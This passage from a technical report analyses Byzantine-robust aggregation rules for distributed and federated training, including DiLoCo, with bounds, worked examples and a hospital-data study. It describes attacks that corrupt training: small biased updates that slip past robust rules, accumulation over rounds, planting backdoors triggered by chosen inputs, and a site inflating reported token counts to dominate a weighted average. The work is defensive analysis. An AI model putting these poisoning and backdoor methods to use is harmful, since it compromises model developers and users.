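4. Here m = n − 1, so (μ − h_min)² is at most (n − 2)s², and so is (h_max − μ)². Dividing by (n − 2)² shows that the squared shift is at most s²/(n − 2).

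Adding up the squared shifts over all the weights gives a total error of at most the honest spread divided by n − 2. The coefficient is therefore at most 1/(n − 2), which equals the lower limit for f = 1, so no rule has a better worst case against one attacker when there are three or more sites.

The earlier five-site example illustrates the second step. The honest average was (3.5, 2), and the highest honest values were 5 and 4. The largest downward shifts are therefore 1.5/3 = 0.5 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67, which give (3, 1.33). The attacker reached this result with the crude vector (−15, −5), so a more careful attack would have gained nothing against the trimmed mean.

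With five sites and two attackers, the median also reaches the limit. If both attackers send very low values, the median is the lowest honest value, and if both send very high values, it is the highest. By Samuelson's inequality for three honest values, the squared distance of either from their mean is at most 2s², so the coefficient is 2. The trimmed mean, which equals the median here, reaches f/(n − 2f) whenever n is greater than 2f. The proof replaces the lowest honest value with the average of the f lowest, whose squared distance from the mean is at most s²(n − 2f)/f.

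The trimmed mean and the median differ when there are five sites and one attacker, and the trimmed mean has the better guarantee because its coefficient is 1/3 and the median's is 1. If the honest values are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the attacker sends 0, the median is 0. Its squared error then equals the honest spread, so the median's coefficient is at least 1, and a similar calculation shows that it is exactly 1.

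An operator who sets f = 2 as a precaution when there is only one attacker triples the worst-case squared error. Setting f too low is worse. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a trimmed mean set for too few attackers has no finite coefficient. For example, if f is set to 1 with five sites, and three honest sites send 0 while two attackers send 1, trimming leaves 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 1/3, even though the honest sites all agree on 0.

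With four sites, the median's coefficient depends on how the software handles an even number of values. If it averages the two middle values, the coefficient is 1/2. If it always returns the lower one, an attacker who sends a very low value can make it return the lowest of the three honest values, and the coefficient rises to 2.

Published guarantees for the trimmed mean are much looser. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, quote the usual coefficient:

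κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

The formula gives 12 for three sites with one attacker, where the exact value is 1. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same formula and calls the rule order-optimal, meaning optimal up to a constant factor. Constant factors matter little when studying how a method behaves as the number of participants grows, but with three sites, a factor of 12 can determine whether a convergence theorem applies.

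### Krum's weaker guarantee

Krum returns a single site's update, so it loses the benefit of averaging. In a five-site example from Bareilles and colleagues, two honest sites send 1, two honest sites send 0, and the attacker also sends 0. Krum returns 0, the most common value, although the honest average is 1/2. The squared error is 1/4, equal to the honest spread, so Krum's coefficient is at least 1, three times the trimmed mean's.

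That bound is for the revised definition of Krum, and another example gives a higher bound for the 2017 definition. Suppose the honest updates are (0, 3), (0, −3), (8, 0) and (8, 0), and the attacker sends (−5, 0). The attacker's two nearest neighbors are (0, 3) and (0, −3), each at a squared distance of 34, so its score is 68. The first two honest updates score 70 each and the other two score 73 each. Krum therefore returns the attacker's vector, which has the lowest score. The honest average is (4, 0), so the squared error is 81, about 3.95 times the honest spread of 20.5. That ratio is nearly twelve times the trimmed mean's worst case.

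Multi-Krum averages several updates, but its coefficient is still above the smallest possible value. Bareilles and colleagues prove that it is at least 4f/(n − 2f), four times that value, when n is greater than 3f. The table compares the rules. For Krum and Multi-Krum, it gives a range that must contain the exact coefficient. These ranges come from Bareilles and colleagues' bounds and, for three sites, the earlier example in which an attacker sent (0.1, 1).

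| Rule | (3,1) | (4,1) | (5,1) | (5,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, exact | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, published ceiling | 12 | 4.5 | 2.67 | 36 |
| Multi-Krum with m = n − f | 3.8 to 9.7 | 2 to 5.8 | 1.3 to 4.4 | 2 to 17.3 |
| Krum (revised) | 8.4 to 11.7 | 0.5 to 8.7 | 1 to 7.8 | 2 to 17.5 |

These are worst cases over all possible updates, so Krum can come closer than the trimmed mean in a particular round, as it did against the crude attack in the earlier example. But an operator who does not know what the attacker will send has more reason to choose the trimmed mean.

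### Why the output can point the wrong way

The coefficient limits the distance between the output and the honest average, but other properties of the honest updates can still be lost. The trimmed mean and the median keep each weight within the range of its honest values, but the whole vector may still point in a direction unlike that of any honest update. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short proof of the range property for the trimmed mean.

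Suppose three sites train a model with two weights. The honest updates are (3, −2) and (−2, 3), and the attacker sends (−10, −10). The coordinate-wise median is (−2, −2). Each coordinate lies within the honest range, and the coefficient is still 1, consistent with the theory. But both honest updates point partly in the direction (1, 1), and the median points in exactly the opposite direction.

A stronger requirement would rule this out by forcing the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two honest updates, the hull is the line segment between them. If every honest update had a positive component in some direction, the output would too.

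Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, worked out how many participants this requires. For vectors with d entries, they prove that participants exchanging messages on a fixed schedule can agree on a vector in the honest hull if and only if

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

The 3f + 1 part applies when participants must agree among themselves without a trusted aggregator. The other part applies even with a trusted aggregator. For example, if the updates from three sites form a triangle, any two corners could be the honest pair, so a safe output would have to lie on all three sides, which have no point in common. With four sites, the updates can form a tetrahedron, whose four faces have no common point either.

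Protecting against one attacker requires at least d + 2 sites, where d is the number of weights in the model. Five sites would be enough for a model with three weights. The 12-billion-parameter model in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiment would need more than 12 billion sites.

Xiang and Vaidya (2016), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, tested whether several milder requirements would need fewer participants. Checking each coordinate separately removes the dependence on d, but checking every pair of coordinates already requires as many participants as the full property. Allowing the output to lie a fixed distance outside the hull does not reduce the number. They could reduce it only by letting the permitted distance grow with the distances between the honest updates. The robustness coefficient similarly permits an error that grows with the honest spread.

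Vaidya and Garg illustrate the gap with three honest vectors: (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Each vector's entries add up to 1, so the entries of any weighted average of them do too. If an attacker at a fourth site sends zeros, the trimmed mean is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), whose entries add up to only 1/2. This output points in the same direction as the honest average but is half as long. Its squared error is exactly half the honest spread, which is the most that one attacker among four sites can cause under this rule, even by sending enormous values.

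With three sites, the geometric median offers some protection that the coefficient does not capture. Its coefficient is also 1, but the lines from its output to the two honest updates always meet at an angle of at least 120 degrees. The output can therefore stray from the segment between those updates by up to 29 percent of the segment's length, compared with up to 50 percent for the coordinate-wise median.

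### When sites hold different data

The limits described so far apply to a single round. Over a whole training run, the guarantee an aggregation rule can give also depends on how much the honest sites' data differ.

*Robust Distributed Learning* describes this disagreement with two numbers, G and B. Let g be the honest sites' average gradient at the current weights, with each site's gradient computed on all of its data. G and B must be large enough that, at every setting of the weights,

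honest spread ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

G bounds the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, because the sites' data favor somewhat different final weights. B limits how quickly the disagreement can grow as the average gradient gets longer.

Allouah and colleagues show why B is necessary with a small example. In a model with one weight θ, one site's gradient is θ and the other's is 0, so the average gradient is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4. No fixed G alone can bound this spread for every θ, but the spread always equals the square of the average gradient, so G = 0 and B² = 1 describe it exactly.

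They prove that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded final error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

If B is zero, this condition is the usual requirement that fewer than half of the sites be Byzantine. Any disagreement that grows with the gradient lowers the breakdown point. With one attacker, B² must be below 1 for three sites, below 2 for four, and below 3 for five. With two attackers among five sites, B² must be below 1/2.

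When G is zero, the three-site condition holds exactly when the angle between the two honest gradients is less than 90 degrees, because only then is their spread smaller than the squared length of their average. If the angle can reach 90 degrees, the guarantee fails, even though two of the three sites are honest.

To prove the result, Allouah and colleagues construct two situations that the algorithm cannot tell apart. In the three-site version, site 1's data strongly favor one set of weights, site 3's strongly favor another, and site 2's weakly favor the same weights as site 3's. The attacker is site 1 in one situation and site 3 in the other. If site 1 is the attacker, the best weights for the two honest sites are the ones site 3's data favor. If site 3 is the attacker, the best compromise between sites 1 and 2 is close to the weights site 1's data favor, because site 2's data have so little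 influence. The more weakly site 2's data favor any weights, the closer this comes to the two-site problem, since site 2 contributes almost nothing.

The threshold is a worst-case limit. Above it, there is a set of losses on which every algorithm fails, but a particular run may still succeed. In one test, ten honest workers each held images of a single handwritten digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers reversed the sign of their gradients. All four robust rules tested, each combined with nearest-neighbor mixing, consistently failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

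Below the threshold, some error remains however long the run lasts. For gradient descent with a rule of coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues bound the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over the run, by a term that shrinks with time plus

κG²/(1 − κB²)

as long as κB² is below 1. The condition keeps the error from growing as large as the gradient itself when G is zero. Because they knew of no rule with the smallest possible κ, a gap remained between the data differences they could show to be fatal and those they could show to be tolerable. The trimmed mean's exact coefficient closes it: substituting κ = f/(n − 2f) turns κB² < 1 into f/n < 1/(2 + B²). With the published coefficient of 12 for three sites, the theorem would apply only if B² were below 1/12.

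For example, if B² is 0.5 and there is one attacker, the lasting error is at most 2G² with three sites and 0.4G² with five. The lower bounds are a quarter of these values, so a better algorithm could improve on them by at most a factor of four. The same differences between honest sites therefore cause much more error with three sites than with five.

### Can a developer avoid this by shuffling the data?

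A developer that owns all its sites can choose what data each one receives. If it shuffles the training data and gives every site a random share, all the honest sites estimate nearly the same gradient. The shares still differ by chance, but the differences shrink as the shares grow. G and B are then close to zero, and three sites with one attacker are well within the limit. Random assignment is not always possible, for example if a law requires some data to stay in one country, or if the developer assigns images to one site and text to another.

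Even after shuffling, sites with statistically identical data send different gradients, because each computes its gradient from a batch rather than its whole share. An attacker can disguise a harmful gradient as this sampling noise. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that the noise leaves a lasting error proportional to κσ² when sites send plain gradients, where σ² is the variance of one site's gradient noise. They also prove a matching lower bound for this method, so training for longer cannot remove the error.

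The remedy is to have each site average its own gradients over time before the aggregator combines them. At each step, the site updates a running average called local momentum,

new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × new gradient

and sends the momentum instead of the gradient. With β = 0.9, the noise in this average has about one nineteenth of the variance of a single gradient's noise, if the noise is independent from step to step. The honest sites' vectors move closer together, which leaves an attacker less room. Ruan and colleagues prove that, with suitably chosen settings, the contribution of sampling noise then fades as the run gets longer. The error from different data remains, and they show that neither method can avoid it.

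The sites have to do the averaging themselves, before aggregation. Momentum that the aggregator applies afterwards, as DiLoCo's outer optimizer does, smooths an output that the attacker has already influenced. An outer gradient combines many local steps, which reduces the noise in a similar way, but Ruan and colleagues' theorems assume that all sites compute gradients at the same weights. In DiLoCo, the sites' weights drift apart between rounds, even if the developer has shuffled the data perfectly.

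## Does the guarantee protect a language-model run over many rounds?

A robust rule with a finite coefficient keeps its output within a fixed multiple of the honest updates' spread from their average. The strength of this guarantee depends on how large the spread is relative to that average. An attacker can shift the output only slightly when honest updates are nearly identical, but when they have almost nothing in common, the rule may permit an error as large as the honest average itself.

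Cosine similarity measures this agreement as the cosine of the angle between two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### How similar are honest updates?

Several teams have measured the similarity of outer gradients, mostly to understand why averaging them works. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, trained models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters, mainly with two replicas (copies of the model that train separately, as sites do). The similarity started at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of training and ended at about −0.1. It was lower overall in larger models, and much higher in the first layer than in the others.

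Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) found more agreement in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*. With a 150-million-parameter model and randomly divided data, the average similarity over the middle half of training was about 0.3 with two replicas and 0.1 with sixteen.

The original DiLoCo experiments by Douillard and colleagues used eight replicas for most of these measurements. Outer gradients were more similar when each replica had a random share of the data than when the team grouped the data by content. They were also more similar when the replicas trained for longer between rounds, perhaps because a longer round averages out more noise. With grouped data, the length of the averaged outer gradient was proportional to one over the square root of the number of replicas. Averaging vectors at right angles to each other gives the same scaling, so this result also suggests a similarity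 close to zero.

Differences in round length and model size may explain part of the gap between 0 and 0.3 at two replicas. The Streaming DiLoCo experiments mostly used 30 or 100 local steps per round, while Khaled and colleagues used 50 or 500. But the two teams also used different outer learning rates, and Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes the model in fragments, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributes. The results for the end of training are harder to reconcile. As the learning rate approached zero, similarity rose in the original experiments with random data but fell below zero in Streaming DiLoCo.

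The effect of the replica count on agreement is also indirect. Replicas do not communicate during a round, so adding a sixteenth can change what the others compute only by changing their starting weights. One possible explanation for the effect is that averaging more replicas removes more noise from those weights, leaving fewer obvious improvements for the replicas to agree on.

An operator planning a large run with outer gradients should probably assume a similarity near zero, given the trend with model size.

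### What this means for three sites

The calculations in this part are this text's own. Suppose that two honest sites send updates of equal length L with cosine similarity c. Their average has length L√((1 + c)/2), and each update lies at a distance of L√((1 − c)/2) from it. With one attacker among three sites, the best possible robustness coefficient is 1, so the attacker may move the output by that same distance. The ratio of permitted displacement to honest signal is therefore

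√((1 − c)/(1 + c))

At c = 0 the ratio is 1, and the permitted error is as large as the honest average. The attacker may not be able to cancel the average exactly, because the median keeps each weight between its two honest values.

If the two honest values for a weight have mean m and lie 2d apart, an attacker who wants to undo progress makes the median m − d when m is positive and m + d when m is negative. This reduces the weight's contribution to progress along the honest average from m² to m² − |m|d. If the entries of the two honest updates are independent draws from the same normal distribution centered on zero, |m|d averages 2/π times as much as m², so 1 − 2/π, or about 36 percent, of the progress along the honest average remains.

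That figure covers a single round, and it is too optimistic for a long run. An honest update contains a part that the sites share and a part that is noise. The noise differs from round to round and mostly cancels, so lasting progress comes from the shared part. If the noise is independent between sites, c is the fraction of an update's squared length that is shared. An attacker who can estimate the shared direction will push against that instead of against the whole average. With normally distributed entries, the fraction of shared progress that survives is

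1 − (√2/π)√((1 − c)/c)

This turns negative when c is below about 0.17.

| Similarity c | Permitted displacement ÷ honest average | Progress left along the honest average | Progress left along the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 63% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 53% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 42% | −35% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 36% | No shared part |
| −0.1 | 1.11 | 30% | No shared part |

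At the similarity of 0.3 that Khaled and colleagues measured, the median slows training considerably but preserves its direction. At 0.1, a well-informed attacker could make the model move backward along the direction in which the honest sites agree. These are averages for an idealized distribution, and real updates are less regular. Sites can also agree somewhat even when their measured similarity rounds to zero. At a similarity of 0.01, the shared part is still a tenth as long as each update.

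More sites help less than one might expect. With one attacker among n sites and the best possible coefficient, the ratio becomes

√((1 − c)/(1 + (n − 2)c))

At c = 0, this ratio is 1 with three, five or fifty sites. Adding honest sites reduces the permitted displacement, but averaging more unrelated updates shortens the honest average by the same factor. Extra honest sites lower the ratio only if their updates partly agree. At c = 0.3, it falls from 0.73 with three sites to 0.61 with five. With two attackers among five sites, the ratio is 2 at c = 0.

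### Gradients exchanged at every step

When sites exchange gradients at every step, their gradients should agree more if the batches are large, because all sites compute gradients at the same weights and larger batches make those gradients less noisy. Let S be the squared length of the gradient without noise and N the squared length of the noise in one site's gradient. With shuffled data, the similarity between two sites' gradients is about S/(S + N), and doubling a site's batch halves N.

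Suppose three sites share a batch whose combined gradient has as much noise as signal. Each site computes a third of the batch, so its gradient has three times as much noise, and the similarity between sites' gradients is 1/4. Raising it to 0.9 would take a batch 27 times as large. The combined gradient would then have very little noise, so most of the extra computation would benefit training little. Per-step gradients can therefore be much more similar than outer gradients, but a developer has a reason not to push the similarity close to 1.

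Taking many local steps does not automatically make the sites' outer gradients agree to the same degree. Noise at each site moves its weights, which changes its next gradient. AdamW's rescaling probably adds to the disagreement, because it lets a weight with a mostly random gradient move about as far as one with a clear signal.

### How small errors add up

In the original DiLoCo experiment, the replicas synchronized 128 times. If each round adds noise of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the combined noise after 128 rounds has a length of about √128, or 11.3. A bias of length 0.1 that always points the same way adds up to 12.8. An attacker who contributes only a tenth as much as the noise in each round can therefore have as much effect over the whole run.

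Momentum at the aggregator makes each push last longer. Khaled and colleagues show that an outer learning rate γ with momentum μ acts like a learning rate of γ/(1 − μ). DiLoCo uses γ = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, which give an effective rate of 7. A push that enters the outer optimizer once moves the weights by seven times its own length in total, but only about a fifth of this movement happens in the same round. Honest updates are multiplied by the same factor, so momentum does not favor the attacker. However, an operator who removes a compromised site should also restore the optimizer's momentum from before the attack, or the weights will continue to drift.

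Honest training offsets some of this accumulation. Suppose the honest gradient for a weight θ is hθ, which pulls the weight toward zero, and the attacker adds a constant push b. The weight stops moving when the two balance, at θ = b/h. If h is large, the honest loss depends strongly on the weight, and the weight barely shifts. If h is close to zero, the weight can drift a long way before the honest gradient balances the push. The lasting error in the convergence theorems reflects this balance, and the theorems provide little information about directions that hardly affect the honest loss.

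### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, consistent changes to many weights can be more effective than large ones. In this attack, corrupted workers send values slightly to one side of the honest average but within the normal variation. Earlier work on robust aggregation had generally assumed that an attacker would need to send large changes.

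Trimmed mean rules keep an attacker's values that are only slightly off, because some honest values are more extreme. Krum can do worse, because it may select the attacker's update and return it whole. In a model with many weights, every honest update is far from the average in at least some weights, whereas the attacker's update is only slightly off in each, so it may have the lowest total distance to the others. The same update can also pass both stages of Bulyan.

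The attacker does not need to see the honest updates. If all workers draw data from the same distribution, the corrupted workers can estimate the normal variation from their own data. Shuffling data between sites reduces the spread among honest updates, but it also lets an attacker learn what an ordinary update looks like. Baruch and colleagues found that corrupting 20 percent of workers, the equivalent of one site in a five-site run, was enough to do serious damage.

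In inner-product manipulation, the attacker tries to make the output point partly opposite to the honest average, so that their inner product is negative and a step that should reduce the loss increases it. A distance guarantee rules this out only if the displacement it permits is shorter than the honest average, which for three sites means a similarity above zero. The similarity measured in Streaming DiLoCo is at or below zero for most of training.

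Time-coupled attacks exploit the accumulation described above. The attacker adds a bias in the same direction every round, and data from one round is not enough to distinguish it from noise. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who also proposed bucketing, showed in 2021 that rules that treat every round separately can therefore fail even if they limit the error in each one. Making such a rule stricter within a round does not solve the problem, because detecting the pattern requires information from earlier rounds.

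### Averaging over time at the sites

With local momentum, each site sends a running average of its gradients instead of its latest gradient, which makes honest updates more alike. For three sites whose per-step gradients have a similarity of 0.25, a momentum setting of 0.9 raises the similarity of their updates to about 0.86, provided that the noise is independent between steps and the underlying gradient changes little over the averaging period. In the idealized model above, the shared progress that remains under a worst-case attack on the median then rises from 22 to 82 percent.

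This limits how much bias the attacker can add in each round, but it does not average out that bias, which keeps the same direction.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) proves that applying a running average twice roughly halves the noise variance compared with averaging once, if each new gradient has a small weight. As with a single average, the error from differences between the sites' data remains.

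DiLoCo could use the same idea by moving its outer momentum from the aggregator to the sites. With a plain average and the same sites in every round, this would change nothing, because averaging the momentum vectors gives the same result as applying momentum to the average. With a median, the order matters, and applying momentum first gives the median less noisy inputs. The benefit is less certain than for per-step gradients. If the true similarity is 0.01, momentum of 0.9 would raise it only to about 0.16, and the momentum would include outer gradients from perhaps ten earlier rounds, when the weights were different.

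### Clipping around the previous aggregate

Centered clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in the same 2021 work, gives the aggregator some memory. The aggregator subtracts its previous output from each update. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to length τ, then averages the n differences and adds the result to the previous output. A single site can therefore contribute at most τ/n to the change in output in one round, whatever it sends.

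The published theorem covers runs in which at most 10 percent of participants are Byzantine, so it does not cover even one attacker in a run with fewer than ten sites.

A simple argument, again this text's own, gives a weaker kind of assurance for small groups. Let R be the greatest distance between an honest update and the honest average, and let D be the most that the honest average changes from one round to the next. If the radius is large enough to leave every honest update unclipped, then with one attacker

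new error ≤ (old error + D + τ)/n

Only a fraction 1/n of the old error carries over, so the error does not grow without limit. The smallest radius that safely leaves the honest updates alone is (nD + (n − 1)R)/(n − 2). With this radius, the error stays at or below

(2D + R)/(n − 2)

as long as it starts there. For five sites, this is a third of 2D + R, and for three sites it is all of it. For two sites, the formula divides by zero, which agrees with the impossibility result for two sites.

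Centered clipping can therefore limit the influence of one attacker among five sites, but the operator must know R and D well enough to set the radius. A radius that is too small also clips honest updates and slows training, while one that is too large gives the attacker more influence.

Centered clipping also needs the previous output to be a useful center. Suppose four honest sites send outer gradients at right angles to one another, and the honest average also turns by a right angle between rounds. The bound then permits an error about 1.5 times as long as the honest average, compared with 1.0 for the trimmed mean. Local momentum makes successive honest vectors more alike, which lowers D, so centered clipping works best with it.

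### Capping the length of each update

Before averaging, the aggregator can also shorten any update longer than a fixed length τ. This is centered clipping with zero as the center, and it needs neither an honest majority nor a record of earlier rounds.

Capping the length of each site's update at τ is one of the few measures that helps with two sites. Without a cap, the Byzantine site can set the average to any value, whereas the cap limits its contribution to a length of τ/2. If τ equals the length of the honest update, the attacker can cancel that update but cannot reverse it. If τ is twice that length, the attacker can make the average point in the opposite direction to the honest update, at half its length.

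A cap on update length puts an absolute limit on the damage per round, even with two sites. An attacker who could previously replace the model in one round now needs many, so the operator has time to notice that the model is getting worse and return to an earlier copy. This is consistent with the proof that no rule can protect two sites, because that proof measures error relative to the honest spread and allows the honest update to have any length. The cap relies on outside knowledge of how long an honest update should be.

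The cap must apply to each site's update separately. If the aggregator shortens only the final average, a compromised site can send a vector large enough to determine the average's direction, which shortening does not change. Clipping inside the sites does not help either, because a compromised site can skip it. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, clipped gradients to a length of 1 during local training but did not clip outer gradients. This is sensible for stable training among honest sites, but it does not limit what a Byzantine site can send.

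DiLoCo's outer gradients become shorter as the inner learning rate falls, so a cap that suits early training will be too loose later. The inner optimizer's settings give a rough upper limit on how far each weight can move. AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so 500 steps at DiLoCo's peak rate of 0.0004 can move it by about 0.2. If the steps were unrelated, the typical movement would be closer to 0.009. A cap at the upper limit would catch an absurd update, but it would still let an attacker move a weight more than twenty times that typical distance. Setting a tighter cap requires measurements from rounds that the operator trusts.

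A cap also doesn't stop slow accumulation. A site that stays just below it can push in the same direction in every round.

### Harms that the guarantee does not exclude

The convergence theorems bound the size of the honest gradient at the weights the run reaches. When this gradient is small, small changes to the weights would barely reduce the loss on the honest data. Many different models can meet this condition, and some may behave very differently on inputs that are rare or absent in those data.

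An attacker can use this freedom to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as one particular image or any image with a certain pattern in the corner. In a language model, the trigger could be an unusual phrase. Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors in models that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, again by corrupting 20 percent of the workers. The corrupted updates stayed within the range the robust rules accepted, and the models' accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer.

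Low accuracy gives an operator a reason to investigate, but a model with a backdoor may pass every ordinary test. Honest sites might not correct the backdoor either, because their data contain no examples on which it causes an error. In terms of the earlier example, h is close to zero, so even a small push can accumulate for a long time. Length caps and momentum can slow the accumulation, but they do not show the operator what the resulting change does.

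The guarantee also does not rule out narrower damage, such as poor performance on a subject that makes up a tiny part of the honest data, because the average loss would hardly change. A compromised site can also steal its copy of the model while sending honest updates.

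## What have tests with four to six participants found?

Researchers seldom test robust rules on such small groups. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, notes that standard evaluations use 20 to 100 artificial participants, made by splitting one public dataset. Two studies from 2026 used four to six participants. One trained medical models across hospitals, and the other trained a model across aircraft operators to predict jet engine failures. In both, the participants kept their data, trained locally for a while and then sent the change in their weights, much as DiLoCo's sites do.

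### Every hospital takes a turn as the attacker

Malkani compared eight rules: the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and centered clipping. The data came from three real medical collaborations.

| Data | Participants | Largest share of the data | Smallest share | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | 40.9% (Cleveland) | 6.2% (Switzerland) | Logistic regression |
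| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | 28.6% (US Northeast) | 4.6% (Canada) | Linear survival model |
| Skin lesions | 6 centers | 53.4% (center 0) | 1.9% (center 5) | Linear layer on top of a fixed image network |

The study included 54,214 training runs. It tested each participant as the single attacker and, with six participants, also tested every pair as attackers. Malkani repeated most settings 20 times with different random seeds. Some attackers trained on wrong labels, some reversed their updates or sent noise, and others used the subtler attacks described earlier. Malkani left out Bulyan throughout, and Krum and Multi-Krum on the heart data, because the groups were too small for these methods.

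With six participants, the robust rules clearly helped. Averaged over attackers and attacks, one Byzantine participant lowered the plain average's test score by 8.8 percentage points on the breast cancer data and 9.4 on the skin data. The robust rules' scores fell by 1.5 to 2.9 points on the breast cancer data and 2.2 to 5.5 on the skin data.

The heart data, the only one of the three groups with fewer than six participants, gave a much less encouraging result. With one attacker among four hospitals, the plain average scored 64.3 percent, the median 64.4, the geometric median 64.1 and centered clipping 65.0, so switching to a robust rule made almost no difference on average.

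### How much of the loss is missing data?

A hospital that turns Byzantine harms the model by removing its honest data from training and by sending false updates that push the model in a bad direction. A robust rule can prevent only the harm from the false updates.

To measure the two separately, Malkani paired each attacked run with a control that simply left out the attacking hospital. The other hospitals processed the same batches in the same order as before, except under the noise attack. The total change in score then splits into two parts:

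attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control)

The first bracket is the loss from missing data, and the second is the damage from the attack itself.

When center 0 attacked on the skin data, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centered clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because center 0's honest data was missing. The attack itself lowered their scores by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the plain average. Without the control that separates these two losses, an operator would see a fall of 11 to 13 points and might discard a rule that was working.

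The heart data is harder to interpret. When Cleveland attacked, the median lost 19.1 points to missing data and nothing measurable to the attack. But the plain average lost only 8.2 points when Cleveland was absent. The figures differ because the control applies each rule to the three remaining hospitals, and the median keeps only the middle value for each weight while the average uses all three. More than half of the 19.1 points therefore seems to come from running a median on three hospitals. Counting losses from both missing data and the attack, the median fell by 18.8 points and the plain average by 15.4.

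### Votes in proportion to data

In the figures so far, every hospital's update has equal weight. Operators often weight each update by the amount of data behind it. This makes sense when averaging honest updates, because those based on more data are usually less noisy, but in a robust rule it can let one participant control the result.

To find a weighted median, the aggregator sorts the proposed values and adds up the participants' shares, starting from the lowest value, and returns the value at which the sum reaches half of the total. On the skin data, the five smaller centers together hold 46.6 percent, so the sum cannot reach half until center 0's share is added, and it always reaches half at that point. The weighted median is therefore center 0's own value for every weight in the model, whatever the other centers propose.

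The weighted geometric median has the same problem. Each update pulls the result toward itself with a force equal to its share. The smaller centers' pulls add up to at most 46.6 percent, which is too little to move the result away from center 0's update. Weighted centered clipping leaves the smaller centers some influence, but center 0 still outweighs all of them together.

The table shows the results when center 0 attacked. The last two columns give each rule's score with no attacker, minus both kinds of loss.

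| Rule | Attack damage, equal votes | Attack damage, weighted | Score under attack, equal votes | Score under attack, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.5 | 17.6 | 30.5 | 21.3 |
| Median | 3.8 | 25.1 | 33.0 | 12.4 |
| Geometric median | 3.3 | 19.5 | 33.2 | 14.9 |
| Centered clipping | 2.9 | 16.1 | 36.1 | 22.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.3 | 3.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Multi-Krum | −2.0 (a gain) | 1.7 | 36.5 | 33.5 |

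Weighting raised the damage from attacks to 16–25 points for the median, geometric median and centered clipping. The weighted median did little better than random guessing. It lost nothing when two of the other centers attacked together, but only because their updates never affected the result.

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum held up because both rules first chose what to keep by counting participants equally, and Malkani applied weights only to the values they kept. Malkani recommends this order to anyone who wants to use weights. Multi-Krum gained slightly because rejecting center 0's bad update made room for center 3's, which it normally dropped.

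An attacker can benefit from weighting even when it holds well under half of the data. The US Northeast holds 28.6 percent of the breast cancer data. When it attacked, weighting increased the damage from 3.6 to 7.9 points for the median, from 6.9 to 14.5 for the geometric median, and from 8.7 to 14.1 for centered clipping.

Absences can also give one site a majority of the data. No hospital in the heart group holds half of the data, but if Hungary is missing, Cleveland holds about 63 percent of what remains. An operator who uses a weighted rule would have to recheck the shares every round.

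### Reported token counts in Decoupled DiLoCo

Malkani assumed that hospitals report the size of their datasets truthfully. The weights in Decoupled DiLoCo depend on a similar assumption. Each learner tells the syncer how many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads) it has processed, and how many steps it has taken, since it last received a given fragment of the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* then gives the learner's update a weight of

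tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor represents the quantity of work and the second its quality, on the reasoning that the same amount of work is worth more when a learner does it in fewer, larger steps.

Because the token count enters twice, doubling it quadruples the weight. Suppose four learners each process T tokens in S steps, so that each has a weight of T²/S and a quarter of the total. If one of them reports 2T tokens at the same step count, its weight becomes 4T²/S, and its share is

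4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4/7

or about 57 percent. This is an inference from the published formula, and no published experiment appears to have tried it.

More generally, among n learners, one that multiplies its token count by r gets a share of r²/(r² + n − 1). That share exceeds one half when r is greater than the square root of n − 1, which is about 1.41 for three learners, 1.73 for four and 2 for five. A learner can also quadruple its weight by reporting a quarter of its true number of steps.

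The danger is greatest if an operator replaces the system's averaging with a robust rule but keeps the weights. A weighted median would then return whatever the learner with 4/7 of the weight sends. A learner could get that share honestly, by having twice the batch size of the other three, and an attacker who later took over that learner would control the result.

The operator can avoid this by giving each site one vote, or by weighting the updates only after trimming. It can also stop relying on the learners' token counts if it sets the batch sizes, because it then knows how many tokens each step uses. A learner can then misreport only its number of steps, and with a fixed batch size, doubling that number only doubles the weight.

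### A standard attack with a strength of zero

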